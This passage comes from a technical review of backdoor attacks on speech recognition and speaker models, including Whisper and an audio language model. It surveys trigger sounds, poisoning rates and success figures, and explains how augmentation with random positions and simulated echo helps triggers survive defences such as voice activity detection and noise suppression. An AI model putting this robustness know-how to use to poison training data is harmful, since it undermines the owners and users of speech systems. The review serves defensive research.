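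Xin and colleagues then varied the attack on the spoken words, using the sound of rain as the trigger. Poisoning 2% of the training clips was enough for a success rate above 90% on both networks. A 0.1-second trigger also succeeded more than 90% of the time, and a 0.8-second trigger close to 100%. They controlled the trigger's loudness by multiplying the rain recording by a blend ratio before adding it to the speech. At a ratio of 0.1, which makes the rain 20 dB quieter than the recording, the success rate was above 85%, and at 0.8 it was close to 100%.

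Xin and colleagues appear to have trained a new model for each setting, so each model was tested on the same short or quiet trigger it had learned. If so, these results don't show whether a trigger still works when it is shortened or weakened after training. A model that has learned one second of loud rain might respond quite differently to a tenth of a second of it.

The experiments did not test whether preprocessing would disable the attack. They included no added filter, codec, noise suppressor or voice activity detector. The only processing was the usual calculation of cepstral coefficients, which was the same in training and in use. Lan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that nobody had examined the attack's robustness to defences.

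In one experiment outside the purely digital setting, Xin and colleagues recorded people speaking while cicadas sang and used the recordings as poisoned training examples. They report that the attack success rate stayed high, so a backdoor can work with a sound recorded in a real room. But because the training examples were recorded that way too, the experiment didn't test what happens when a model learns a clean digital trigger and later receives a recorded one.

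### How speech can hide a trigger

A whistle that passes the low-pass filter still has to stand out from the speech. Most of these models work from the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, so the effect of a trigger depends on its strength relative to the speech in the same band at the same moment. If the speech has energy S there and the trigger has energy T, the trigger raises the band's level by about:

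$$\Delta = 10\,\log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{T}{S}\right)\ \text{dB}$$

A trigger played during a pause might have 100 times the energy of the background and raise the sound level by 20 dB. The same trigger adds 3 dB to speech of equal energy, but only 0.04 dB to a vowel with 100 times the trigger's energy, a change that a model could hardly use.

Noise suppression depends on the same ratio. A common type of suppressor estimates S and T in each band and multiplies the band's amplitude by S/(S + T). In the pause, this factor is about 0.01, so the trigger almost disappears. Under the vowel, it is 0.99, so the suppressor removes almost nothing. Suppression therefore works best where the model can most easily detect the trigger, and has little effect where speech already masks it.

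A whistle has an advantage here because its energy is concentrated in a narrow band. Vowels have most of their energy at lower frequencies, so a 3 kHz whistle can be the loudest sound in its band while somebody is talking. However, a noise suppressor could turn down that band and keep the rest of the speech. Rain is spread over many bands, and speech will cover some of them at any moment.

The suppressor also has to estimate the noise correctly. Older designs measure noise during pauses in speech and assume it changes slowly, which works for steady rain. But a short whistle or finger snap may end before the estimate adjusts. Neural networks trained on recorded noise can remove brief sounds too, provided the training noise included similar ones.

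None of the main studies of audible triggers tested an ordinary noise suppressor of either kind. The closest result is from Xin and Lv. Their learned time-frequency mask cut the success rate of an environmental trigger from 98.76% to 4.11%, but they trained the mask on recordings that contained the trigger.

### Finger snaps and car horns in Whisper

Voice activity detection is the one routine operation that researchers have tested thoroughly on audible triggers. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini and colleagues tested it in a scenario where a laboratory adapts Whisper to take spoken instructions for a robotic vehicle. They used the smallest version of Whisper, with 39 million parameters. Seven people each recorded 100 commands, and 560 of these recordings went into the training set. Copies with added background noise and some recordings of noise alone increased the set to 1,700.

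Bartolini and colleagues poisoned the data by attaching a sound to the beginning or end of a recording and adding a command to its transcript. The sounds were a finger snap, a car horn, a forklift's reversing alarm with two or three beeps, and a hydraulic lift. The commands ranged from "reboot" to "move forward and stop". After fine-tuning, Whisper transcribed the sound as the command. Unlike the attack on ten-word classifiers, this one leaves the real speech in the transcript and adds the attacker's phrase beside it.

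With 5% of the data poisoned, every trigger succeeded about 90% of the time when it came before or after speech, and the word error rate on ordinary commands changed by less than half a percentage point. The only low success rate was for the hydraulic lift played on its own, which barely reached 60%. Bartolini and colleagues suspect that it resembled the workshop noise in the training data. This is plausible because the noise-only recordings had empty transcripts, which would have taught the model to write nothing for such sounds.

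For the defence, Bartolini and colleagues placed a small neural network called Silero VAD in front of Whisper. It divides the recording into chunks of 512 or 1,024 samples (32 or 64 milliseconds) and scores each chunk for how likely it is to contain speech. The defence discards chunks that score below a threshold, joins the rest and passes them to Whisper. They also turned the volume down before scoring and restored it afterwards, because they had found that this lowered the scores of other sounds but hardly affected those of speech.

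They tried the defence on five backdoored models, one for each sound, with 2% of the training data poisoned. It almost eliminated the finger snap and the hydraulic lift at every threshold. The car horn and the two alarms were harder to remove, especially after speech or with people talking in the background. In the worst case, a car horn after a spoken command, the success rate fell only from about 90% to about 60%. (These figures are averages over several volume and chunk settings, so a well-chosen setting may do better.)

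Silero VAD probably does poorly at removing a horn after speech because each of its scores depends partly on the preceding chunks of audio. When the horn sounds straight after a long sentence, rather than before it, the speech can keep the score above the threshold, and part of the horn gets through.

Stronger filtering also removed some real speech. The word error rate rose from 1% without the detector to 9.5% with the most damaging settings. Bartolini and colleagues suggest a compromise that stops most of the attacks with a word error rate of 4%. That might be acceptable to the owner of a robot that moves heavy equipment, but not to someone dictating a letter.

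### Sounds that overlap the words

A voice activity detector can remove a sound that falls in a pause, but it has to keep any sound that overlaps a word. If m(t) is 1 where the detector keeps the audio and 0 where it discards it, the trigger δ(t) is reduced to m(t)δ(t), as long as the trigger doesn't change the detector's decisions.

Bartolini and colleagues always attached their triggers before or after the command, so they did not test triggers that overlap it. In their closest test, they played the triggers over unintelligible background talk. This was one of the conditions in which the detector did worst against the horn and the alarms. They suggest the mixture of talk and trigger was too complex to separate.

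The full-length sounds that Xin and colleagues used would be difficult to remove for the same reason. If the word "stop" takes up half of a one-second clip, a detector that cuts the clip perfectly still leaves half a second of whistle, and their models could learn a much shorter trigger than that. Their short triggers would probably be easier to remove, because they started every trigger at the first sample of the clip, and the first tenth of a second in these recordings is often silent.

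A sound placed in a pause is easy for the model to detect but also easy to cut out. Placing it under loud speech makes it hard to cut out, but it may then be too faint to work. A loud, narrow-band sound during a word avoids both problems but is obvious to anyone in the room.

### Clicks at random moments

In the real world, a trigger will rarely occur at the same point as in the training clips. Lan and colleagues found that a whistle worked better when its position in the poisoned clips varied than when it was fixed (56.65% against 36.17%). The 2025 study *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* always uses random positions for its triggers, which are clicks from objects such as pens, keyboards and computer mice. Each click lasts 220 milliseconds and overlaps the speech, so a voice activity detector would often be unable to remove it without removing speech too.

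The experimenters trained a speaker identification model on 5,994 speakers from VoxCeleb2, a large collection of interviews. In the simplest version, they added a click to a fifth of the recordings of 250 speakers and relabelled them as one target speaker, which altered 0.85% of the training set. With the click at the same level as the speech, the attack succeeded 97.49% of the time. The model's accuracy on clean recordings was 92.14%, compared with 92.17% for a model trained on unaltered data.

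They then trained models with the click at random levels between −3 and +3 dB and tested them at three fixed levels:

| Level in the test | Attack success rate, one target speaker | Average attack success rate, 50 target speakers |
|---|---|---|
| −3 dB | 84.83% | 59.81% |
| 0 dB | 90.31% | 68.92% |
| +3 dB | 93.32% | 69.06% |

The study defines these levels inconsistently. Its description of the method uses the standard formula, in which −3 dB makes the click twice as powerful as the speech, but its discussion of the results treats +3 dB as the louder click. The second reading is more likely to be right, because louder triggers generally work better, as Li Xinyuan and colleagues found with a car horn. Either way, a fourfold change in the click's power changed the success rate for one target by only 8.5 percentage points.

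This doesn't show that training with varied levels made the backdoor more durable, because the model trained only at 0 dB did better at that level and the experimenters did not test it at −3 or +3 dB. The clicks were also very loud by the standards of this research. Relative to the speech, they had roughly 500 to 2,000 times the power of the 30 dB trigger that Lan and colleagues use.

The experimenters tested no preprocessing defence and added all the clicks digitally. They did train the model with background noise and simulated room echo, a routine way to make speaker recognition more reliable, and it still learned the backdoor.

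In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) used a typewriter click of the same length to attack a system that combines an audio encoder with a language model. One click at a random moment was enough to change the system's answer about a speaker's emotion, gender or age. To replace a whole transcript, they had to repeat the click every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, which worked 99.2% of the time. A defence that removed most of the clicks might therefore protect the transcript, but a single remaining click could still change the answer about the speaker.

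### A quieter siren, a different order and a real room

The click study left open what happens when a trigger is quieter in use than in training. Yun and colleagues tested this with a siren and a backdoored HuBERT model adapted for transcription. Their attack ruins the transcript instead of inserting a chosen phrase, so a high word error rate means that the trigger worked. A model trained with the siren at 10 dB got 98.4% of words wrong when the siren played at the same level. The figure was 93.1% at 15 dB and 53.7% at 20 dB. A model trained at 20 dB still got 93.4% wrong at that quieter level. (The labels in the published table are ambiguous, but the results for the clean model show which level belongs to training and which to use.)

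A processing step that lowers the siren by 10 dB relative to the speech would therefore weaken the first model's backdoor considerably without disabling it. Turning down the whole recording would not have this effect.

Yun and colleagues placed the siren at random points, so its exact timing did not matter. But an attacker can also design a trigger that depends on timing. In another experiment, they trained a model to respond to a beep followed by a bark. That sequence raised the word error rate to 81.9%, while the reverse order gave 12.5% and either sound alone gave less than 15%. A voice activity detector that removed either sound would probably disable such a trigger.

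They also played the siren in a room, with a loudspeaker one metre from a laptop's microphone. The backdoored model got 80.7% of words wrong when speech and siren came from the same loudspeaker and 82.7% when they came from two, compared with 99.9% for the digital files. The recording conditions caused some of the errors in the room, since a clean model also got about 25% of words wrong there. Most of the effect still survived playback and re-recording, with no special preparation for either.

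### Which parts of the claim have researchers measured?

The sentence by Xiong and colleagues lists filtering, resampling, quantisation and compression. The natural-sound, Whisper and click studies did not test any of these as a defence. Xiong and colleagues measured how preprocessing affects their own trigger, but that trigger changes the phase of the speech and adds no sound. The general claim is therefore untested for whistles, horns and clicks in these studies.

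These papers also merely assert that a low-pass filter leaves a whistle intact, but this follows from the frequencies as long as the cutoff is well above the whistle. There is no equally simple argument that a whistle survives compression.

Yun and colleagues tested a cruder form of damage by deleting a share of the input frames, the short slices of audio that the model processes. This resembles the random deletion of samples that weakened the whistle in Lan and colleagues' tests, but they saw no benefit. With 10% of the frames deleted, the siren still produced a word error rate of 98.4%, while the rate on clean speech rose only from 11.4% to 12.9%. At 40%, the test is uninformative because the word error rate was 83.2% even without the siren.

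The claim is best supported for voice activity detection, which weakened all five triggers in Whisper when they came before or after the speech. Those tests were digital, covered one detector and one small model, and did not include a trigger played during the spoken command.

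## How can poisoned data be augmented so that a trigger survives?

Preprocessing often disables a trigger by changing it into a form that was not in the training data. An attacker can prepare for this by planting many distorted versions of the trigger in that data, for example at different moments, at different volumes or with different amounts of echo, all with the same target label. Developers routinely train speech models on varied copies of their data, a technique called augmentation, so that the models work despite noise and distance. The same technique can make a backdoor more durable.

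### What the distorted versions have in common

Suppose every poisoned clip starts with the whistle that turns "stop" into "go", always at the same volume. The model could fit those clips equally well by responding to any energy around 3 kHz, to energy there only in the first tenth of a second, or to one exact pattern of strengths across several frequency bands. The second rule fails when the whistle comes later, and the third fails when an echo smears the pattern. If the poisoned clips include late whistles and echoing ones, neither of those rules fits the labels, so training pushes the model towards the energy around 3 kHz that all the versions share.

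As a formula, training on distorted triggers looks for the model with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim H}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(h(x_i+\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

Here x₁ to x_N are the clips that the attacker poisons, δ is the trigger and y* is the target label. f_θ is the model, and θ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. H is a collection of distortions, each with some probability, and h is one distortion drawn from it at random. The loss L is small when the model's output matches the label and large when it does not. 𝔼 is the average over the distortions that might be drawn. The unpoisoned clips add a similar term with their correct labels, which keeps benign accuracy high.

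With enough poisoned clips, applying one random distortion to each comes close to the full average. An attacker who only supplies data chooses the distortions, and the model's owner unknowingly carries out the minimisation when training the model. Research on adversarial inputs uses nearly the same formula under the name "expectation over transformation", but there θ stays fixed and the attacker adjusts δ.

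The variation can also be natural. When a person's voice is the trigger, as in the attack by Krčo and colleagues, every poisoned recording has a different waveform, so the model has to learn something about the voice itself. They therefore expected the backdoor to withstand noise and echo, and on average it largely did. But with added noise the result averaged 81.4%, give or take 27.7 points between training runs, so some of their models were much more fragile than others.

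A property that varies freely during training also becomes a poor trigger. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) tested several properties of sound as triggers in audio language models. Background noise and speaking rate worked more than 90% of the time on average, while the models barely responded to volume. One likely reason is that such models train on recordings made at many volumes, where loudness doesn't help predict the right answer.

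The model's owner can strengthen a backdoor without knowing it. If the owner adds noise and echo to every training clip, including the poisoned ones, the model trains on distorted versions of the trigger that still carry the attacker's label. The speaker models in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* learned their click triggers under this kind of routine augmentation. An operation that removes the trigger weakens the backdoor, because the poisoned clips keep their wrong label but no longer contain a trigger for the model to associate with it.

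### Where the protection ends

The average includes only distortions in H, so if a codec is not in H, the model's response to the trigger after that codec does not affect the loss. The backdoor may still work, but only if the codec changes the trigger in much the same way as a distortion in H. A model trained on short and long echoes will probably handle an echo of medium length, but there is little reason to expect it to handle a shift in pitch. A modest shift in frequency was enough to disable the phase trigger of Xiong and colleagues.

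Augmentation cannot make a trigger survive a distortion h that removes it completely, as conversion to 16 kHz removes a 21 kHz tone. The model then receives identical inputs for the poisoned clip and the clean one, so it cannot give the target label for one and the correct label for the other. Adding the distorted poisoned clips to the training set would only teach it to mislabel ordinary speech.

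A high average success rate can hide a complete failure. If a backdoor always works under 19 equally likely distortions and never under the twentieth, its average success rate is 95%, but a system that applies the twentieth to every recording is safe from it. A claim that a trigger is "robust" means little without a list of the distortions and the result for each.

Learning to recognise a trigger in many forms is also harder than learning a single form, and the extra forms may overlap with ordinary speech. This may be why, in the click study, the model trained at a single level did better at that level than the one trained on a range of levels.

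### Sounds that occur without the attacker

Many audio backdoors need somebody to play the trigger, which increases the risk of detection, as Xin and colleagues point out. In *Opportunistic Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) proposed an alternative that uses sounds from the device's surroundings, together with a poisoning method called dual-adaptive augmentation. "Opportunistic" means that the backdoor activates when a suitable sound happens to occur near the device, without a loudspeaker or any action by the attacker at that moment.

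Later papers describe this work only briefly and second-hand. According to Lan and colleagues, its central component is a strategy for choosing the ambient sound most likely to occur around the target. They list one dataset, Speech Commands, and one type of model, a recurrent network, in its experiments. *Evil Operation* (2023) says only that environmental sounds can activate the attack. Neither account explains what "dual" refers to in the augmentation's name or reports how often the attack succeeded.

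Lan and colleagues object that the attack assumes an attacker who can do more than contribute a few correctly labelled clips, and that it leaves labels that do not match the recordings. They add that the backdoor may stay inactive for a long time because the attacker does nothing to activate it. Liu and colleagues tested only one defence, fine-tuning, which means training the model further in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. They did not examine whether people notice the trigger or whether it works at any position in a recording.

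Trigger position, which was not tested, matters more here than in other attacks because nobody controls when an ambient sound, such as a passing car, begins. If a model learned its trigger at one fixed point in each clip, ambient sounds would usually occur at the wrong moment to activate it.

A rough calculation shows how rarely such a backdoor might activate. Suppose a sound lasts two seconds and occurs at random six times an hour, and each spoken command lasts one second. The two overlap if the sound starts within a three-second window, so the chance for each command is about 6 × 3 / 3,600, or 0.5%. For someone who gives 40 commands a day, an overlap would happen about once every five days, and not every overlap would activate the backdoor. An owner who tested 1,000 commands in the same place would see at most about five extra errors, which would be hard to notice if the model already got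 50 of them wrong.

A more common sound would activate the backdoor more often, but it might be a worse trigger because clean training recordings from the same surroundings would contain it with correct labels, which trains the model to ignore it. The hydraulic lift sound in *Hidden in Plain Sound* may be an example, since it may resemble workshop noise.

### A trigger that works at any position

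In their FlowMur attack, Lan and colleagues add the trigger at a random point in each poisoned clip, so the model cannot rely on where it occurs. The trigger is a short burst of noise with no recognisable meaning, which they find by searching for a sound that moves a stand-in model towards the target label wherever they insert it. The attacker has no access to the target model, so the stand-in has a different design and is trained mostly on different words.

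A half-second trigger can start at any of 8,001 samples in a one-second clip at 16 kHz. But the model uses features computed every 512 samples, so only about 16 placements produce clearly different features. This may be why a limited number of poisoned clips can cover the possible placements.

Lan and colleagues compared their trigger with a whistle on four tasks. In one version of the whistle attack the sound had a fixed position in the poisoned clips, and in the other its position varied:

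| Task | Whistle, fixed position | Whistle, random position | FlowMur trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten English words (Speech Commands) | 36.17% | 56.65% | 99.83% |
| Eight Persian football terms | 25.76% | 56.33% | 98.29% |
| Longer English commands | 9.19% | 43.59% | 89.05% |
| Speaker recognition | 14.43% | 59.49% | 98.20% |

Only the position changed between the two whistles, so the difference in their results shows the effect of augmentation. That difference was 20 percentage points for the English words and 45 for speaker recognition. A fixed position did worst in the two lower rows, where the recordings last several seconds and leave more room for a trigger to move. The remaining increase, from 56.65% to 99.83% on the English words, comes from replacing the whistle with an optimised sound, not from augmentation.

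When the trigger lasted only a tenth of a second, however, the randomly placed whistle did better than the optimised sound. Lan and colleagues explain that a shorter trigger has more positions to cover, which makes a suitable sound harder to find. They add that even a brief whistle has a distinctive feature that a model learns easily.

Varying the position also helped to hide the attack. When Lan and colleagues poisoned every clip of the target word, the training data had no clean examples of that word and benign accuracy fell sharply, though it fell least with the FlowMur trigger. They suggest that a quiet trigger at random positions disturbs a different part of each recording, so the model can still learn the whole word from the clips combined.

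Lan and colleagues scale the trigger in each training clip to 30 dB below the speech, so louder recordings get louder triggers. This makes the trigger harder to hear in quiet recordings. But because the ratio of trigger to speech never changes, the model is not trained to recognise a trigger that preprocessing has weakened relative to the speech.

The choice of stand-in model had little effect as long as the stand-in and the target were both convolutional. Lan and colleagues tested 16 combinations of the two on the English words. All nine combinations of convolutional networks gave success rates above 99%, while those with at least one recurrent network ranged from 92.85% to 97.34%. On the Persian words, one combination with a recurrent target fell to 78.33%. A trigger that withstands changes in position can therefore be less effective when the victim uses a different kind of model from the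 stand-in.

### Background noise and real rooms

To prepare the attack for real rooms, Lan and colleagues used 100 recordings of ambient noise. They added random noise while designing the trigger, and again to the training clips of the target word. In the terms of the formula, they added noise to H. They then played poisoned clips through a loudspeaker and recorded them again in a laboratory and a restaurant. With an iPhone as the loudspeaker and a MacBook one metre away as the microphone, the results were:

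| Place and language | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, English | 94.81% | 82.67% |
| Laboratory, Persian | 88.04% | 80.48% |
| Restaurant, English | 72.69% | 63.56% |
| Restaurant, Persian | 69.86% | 60.69% |

With other devices, the success rate fell to 75.24% in the laboratory and 59.40% in the restaurant. It also fell with distance, especially in the restaurant, where the model misrecognized more than a quarter of ordinary words. A device that performed like this would be of limited use even without an attack.

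At one metre, in one of these settings, preparing for noise raised the attack success rate by 8.06 percentage points and benign accuracy by 7.41. Without this preparation, the trigger evidently still worked more than half the time. Lan and colleagues added noise both when designing the trigger and to the training clips, but they report only the combined effect, so the experiment does not show which step made the difference. The similar rise in benign accuracy suggests that much of the benefit was a general tolerance of noise.

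The added noise itself could explain part of the result. Only clips of the target word received it, so the model could have learned to associate noise with that word. A noisy room would then sometimes produce the target label even without the trigger. Benign accuracy limits how large this effect can be. In the restaurant, the model got 27.3% of the English words wrong. Even if all of those errors were clips of other words labeled as the target, they would make up about 30% of such clips, less than half of the 63.56% success rate, so the trigger must account for the rest.

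That is surprising because the trigger was so faint. The experimenters played the clips at 55 dB, about the level of conversation. If the usual ratio of 30 dB applied, the trigger reached only about 28 dB during the half second it lasted. The background noise was 38 dB in the laboratory, roughly ten times the trigger's power, and 50 dB in the restaurant, more than a hundred times its power. The trigger may have stood out in frequency bands where the room was quiet. A test with the same noise and no trigger, reported word by word, would show how much the trigger contributed.

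Six volunteers then spoke the commands live in the laboratory while the phone played the trigger from a metre away. Benign accuracy was above 90% for each person, and the attack succeeded more than 79% of the time. Here the trigger was much louder. Lan and colleagues played it at 55 dB, the same level as the speech, and tried other levels too:

| Trigger volume | 45 dB | 50 dB | 55 dB | 60 dB | 65 dB |
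|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 57.96% | 79.63% | 81.48% | 92.96% | 94.07% |

The model had learned the trigger at 30 dB below the speech, but it still responded to a much louder one, as with the phase trigger of Xiong and colleagues. In the attack on live speech, however, the trigger lost most of its secrecy because, as Lan and colleagues concede, a high volume makes it easy to detect.

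### What listeners noticed

Lan and colleagues also tested whether people notice the trigger in a training set. They explained backdoor attacks to 20 volunteers and played each of them 100 clips, 70 of which were unaltered. The volunteers labelled each clip "clean", "suspicious" or "unsure". They called 78.4% of the unaltered clips clean, compared with 68% of those with the trigger 30 dB below the speech and 72% at 40 dB. At 20 dB, they called 32% clean and 62% suspicious.

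In a second test, the volunteers judged fewer clips to be clean when the trigger was a whistle, only 19.5% when it was fixed and 18% when it was randomly placed, although they were often unsure rather than suspicious. Lan and colleagues think a whistle is ordinary on its own but stands out when it keeps recurring. Ambient triggers in general have this problem, since a sound that is normal in a café can seem odd in hundreds of recordings of single words.

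The study supports a modest conclusion, because each trigger's figure rests on ten clips and the gap between 68% and 78.4% suggests that some listeners heard something. It covers only digital clips in which the trigger was much quieter than the speech, so it provides no evidence about the trigger that the experimenters played at conversational volume in the laboratory.

### A test outside the training distortions

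The sample-deleting "filter" that Lan and colleagues used as a defence is a useful check on the limits of their augmentation, because they did not train the trigger to withstand it. (They say that the deleted samples are "chosen uniformly", which could mean at random or at even intervals.)

They reason that slight damage should leave ordinary predictions alone but upset those that depend on a trigger. As the deletions increased, the FlowMur trigger lost its effect more slowly than the whistles did, so it could tolerate some distortion of a kind that was not in its training data. It is unclear how much of this tolerance came from augmentation, because the optimised trigger also started with a far higher success rate than the whistles.

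### Attackers who also shape the model

Before FlowMur, Shi and colleagues had already varied the trigger's position in a 2022 attack, which Lan and colleagues credit as the first to do so. The attack moved the trigger at random while adjusting it and the model together, so that each could adapt to the other. In the formula, this joint adjustment means minimising over both θ and δ. Shi and colleagues reported an average success rate above 99%, both digitally and over the air, for speech commands and speaker recognition.

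That figure depends on a much stronger attacker, who controls the model's training and can alter the whole dataset. The trigger was also audible, although it resembled ordinary sounds such as birdsong. According to Lan and colleagues, the only defence in the study was fine-pruning, which removes parts of a network that clean inputs seldom activate.

*Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a trigger designed to be inaudible and to work at any position in a clip. The method treats the spectrogram as an image made by adding together regular ripples, some broad and some fine. The researchers measure which ripples most affect a clean model's output and build the trigger from faint versions of those. The trigger's energy is spread thinly over the ordinary speech range, up to 8 kHz, so an attacker can play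 it through a normal loudspeaker. Because the trigger is meant to be inaudible, the attacker can also play it in a loop, and the training clips include it from random starting points.

The attacker either supplies only data, with changed labels, or controls training. In digital tests, both kinds of attacker achieved success rates above 98% on command and speaker recognition, with small losses of accuracy on clean audio.

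### The effect of simulated echo

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of what augmentation does for a trigger over the air. A room turns a sound into a sum of delayed and weakened copies of itself. If r(k) is the strength of the copy that arrives k samples late, the microphone receives:

$$\delta'(t) = \sum_k r(k)\,\delta(t-k)$$

The list of values r(k) is the room's impulse response. (The echo of a particular room can even serve as a trigger in its own right.) Zhang and colleagues simulated many box-shaped rooms, with random dimensions and positions for the loudspeaker and microphone, and used the resulting echoes to distort the trigger in training. They then compared models trained with and without this step in two real offices and an apartment. In some tests a loudspeaker played speech with the trigger already mixed in, and in others three volunteers spoke while it played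 only the trigger. The attack success rates, over all rooms, distances and speakers, were:

| Attacker and test | Without simulated echo | With simulated echo |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies data, recorded speech | 41.0–49.5% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Supplies data, live speech | 35.0–41.0% | 65.5–72.0% |
| Controls training, recorded speech | 63.0–75.5% | 84.0–93.0% |
| Controls training, live speech | 40.5–44.0% | 73.0–76.0% |

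The simulation nearly doubled the success rate for the attacker who only supplied data. It used no measurements from the three real rooms, so the sampled distortions only needed to resemble the real ones. Control over training helped most when the attacker had not prepared for echo. Once the training data included echo, the success rates of the attackers with and without that control differed by only a few points on recorded speech.

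Preparation seems to matter more for some triggers than for others. The siren that Yun and colleagues tested needed no special preparation to work in a room. A siren is still recognisable after it echoes, but an echo would blur the fine detail of a faint pattern spread over the whole spectrogram. This would explain why simulated rooms helped the pattern so much.

The tests were fairly small, with 200 recorded clips and three speakers, and all of them used one convolutional network. Even without a backdoor, that network recognised only about 74% of clean digital clips from a set of 30 words. White noise from a second loudspeaker, at 45 and 55 dB, reduced the attack's success on recorded speech by at most 9.5 percentage points.

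### How faint was the frequency trigger?

Zhang and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio differently from most papers. They compare the trigger with the background noise, so a negative figure means that the trigger is quieter than the noise. This is a sensible way to judge whether people can hear the trigger, but the figures are not comparable with the 30 dB reported by Lan and colleagues, who compare the speech with the trigger.

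The figures are hard to accept as a description of the whole trigger. They go as low as −95.5 dB for the attacker who controls training, while a later comparison gives −7.71 dB for the same type of attack. A 16-bit file spans only about 96 dB from its smallest step to its loudest sound, so a trigger 95 dB below the background noise would hardly change a single sample, and no ordinary loudspeaker could reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues average over a short period, such as the first 0.2 seconds, so an especially quiet opening could explain the extreme values.

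Their preprocessing tests raise the same doubt. When they rounded the audio from 16 bits to 8, which leaves 256 levels, the attack success rate fell only from 98.94% to 98.07%. Rounding that coarse should destroy much of a trigger far quieter than the noise. Either the trigger was louder than the lowest figures suggest, or the speech and noise pushed the signal across rounding steps often enough that the model could still detect the trigger.

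A median filter of three to nine samples also had little effect, with the success rate staying at 96.75% or higher. But the recordings were sampled at 48 kHz, so nine samples last only 0.19 milliseconds, less than one cycle of a 5 kHz tone. A filter this short mainly smooths high frequencies and leaves most of the speech range unchanged. Benign accuracy also barely changed, so neither test was very hard for the trigger to survive. Both tests also used the stronger attacker.

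Zhang and colleagues argue that people who listen to the poisoned data would notice nothing, but an inaudible trigger does not hide the changed labels. Lan and colleagues avoid mismatches between audio and label by poisoning only correctly labelled clips of the target word, but they altered 70% of those clips in most of their experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' main tests, the data supplier needed to poison about 5% of the whole training set.

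## What if the trigger is a change to the speech itself?

With a transformation trigger, the attacker alters the speech itself by raising its pitch, slowing it down or delaying some of its frequencies. The recording still contains only one voice, so a defender has no added sound to separate out and delete, as they might with a whistle played over a word.

### Why a filter cannot subtract the trigger

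When an attacker adds a whistle δ, a linear filter h leaves h(δ), whatever the speech. When the attacker applies a transformation S instead, this much of the trigger remains after the filter:

$$r = h(S(x)) - h(x) = h(S(x) - x)$$

The difference S(x) − x comes from the speech. It is strong where the speech is strong, stops when the speaker stops, and changes with every word. If S only shifts phases, the difference contains no frequency that the speech lacks, so a filter cannot remove it without also removing speech.

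The signal-to-noise ratio is a poor measure of how audible such a trigger is. If a phase change delays a frequency by half a cycle, it turns the wave upside down, and the difference between the original and altered waves has twice the original's amplitude. Counted as added noise, the trigger would be 6 dB louder than the speech at that frequency, yet a listener might not notice it.

A filter can still defeat a transformation that affects only the frequencies the filter discards. StealthPhase, an earlier attack that Xiong and colleagues re-ran for comparison, replaces the phases of speech above about 3.3 kHz. A telephone line cuts off at about 3.4 kHz, so it should remove nearly all of that trigger. Other operations can cancel a transformation completely. If the trigger were doubled volume, level normalisation would give the model the same clip with or without it.

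### Changes to pitch, speed, loudness and emotion

In *Toward Stealthy Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined an additive trigger with a transformation. They raised the pitch of each poisoned command by five semitones, which turns a 150 Hz voice into a 200 Hz one, and hid a short high-pitched tone under the loudest part of the word. They argue that a filter may remove the tone but cannot restore the voice's original pitch.

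To test this, they gave the backdoored model commands with raised pitch but no tone, as if a filter had removed it perfectly. The backdoor still usually worked, though the attack success rate fell from 95.78% to 65.04% with ten words and from 96.63% to 70.62% with 30.

Their other trigger was a change of timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different at the same pitch. Voice-conversion software replaced the speaker's voice in every poisoned command with the same new voice. When a phone recorded the commands from a loudspeaker half a metre away, the timbre trigger worked 80% of the time on average and the pitch trigger only 53%. Cai and colleagues think the phone failed to capture the pitch trigger's high tone, which would mean that the added sound was again the fragile part.

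*Speed Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on speaker recognition that slows recordings to 0.8 times their normal speed. One version also lowers the pitch, like a record on a slow turntable. The other keeps the pitch by cutting the speech into overlapping pieces and spacing them out. Noise reduction left benign accuracy above 90% and the attack success rate above 99% for both versions, which makes sense because the recordings contained no added noise to remove. A low-pass filter cut benign accuracy to 66.82% for the version with lowered pitch, but the attack still succeeded 99.14% of the time.

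In a conference room, the version of the trigger that slows speech without changing its pitch succeeded 90% of the time on 100 clips, against models that Ye and colleagues had trained with simulated echo and noise. They also argue that the trigger is inconspicuous because people naturally vary how fast they talk. But their experiments used speech slowed by software, which can leave faint traces where it joins pieces of audio. The model may have learned those traces rather than the slower pace. A test with people who deliberately speak slowly would settle this.

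A trigger can also be a change in loudness. In their 2026 work on modulation, Cai and colleagues made the volume of a voice rise and fall in a slow, regular wave. They call a second version "frequency modulation", but it also seems to change the loudness rather than the pitch, because they describe multiplying the speech by a slow wave whose own rate varies. Over the air, the two versions succeeded 81% and 83% of the time on average.

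Cai and colleagues describe their triggers as resilient to distortion and compression, but they tested no filter or codec. A low-pass filter should preserve the pattern, because every frequency gets louder and quieter together. Automatic gain control seems a bigger threat, because it evens out slow changes in level.

The attack may also be less reliable than it first appeared. When Xiong and colleagues re-ran the loudness version against RawNet3, a speaker recognition model that takes the waveform directly as input, it succeeded 61.27% of the time on LibriSpeech. Cai and colleagues had reported 96.62% for the same model and dataset. Both groups poisoned 5% of the training data and used the same strength of modulation, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

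The emotional triggers in *EmoBack* change pitch, loudness, pace and pauses at once. The researchers used real recordings of people speaking with different emotions, and relabelled those with the trigger emotion as the target speaker. The highest attack success rate was 98.9%, on Chinese speech, with a neutral tone as the trigger.

A neutral tone is a strange trigger because people speak that way much of the time. The researchers relabelled every neutral recording they kept, so the model never learned to recognise anyone from neutral speech. Its high benign accuracy seems to apply only to speech in the other emotions. In use, the model would misidentify almost everyone who spoke normally, and its owner would soon notice. An angry or surprised voice would be a more plausible trigger.

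### A trigger made of delays

GDBack, the phase attack by Xiong and colleagues, uses an all-pass filter to delay some frequencies more than others without changing how loud any of them are.

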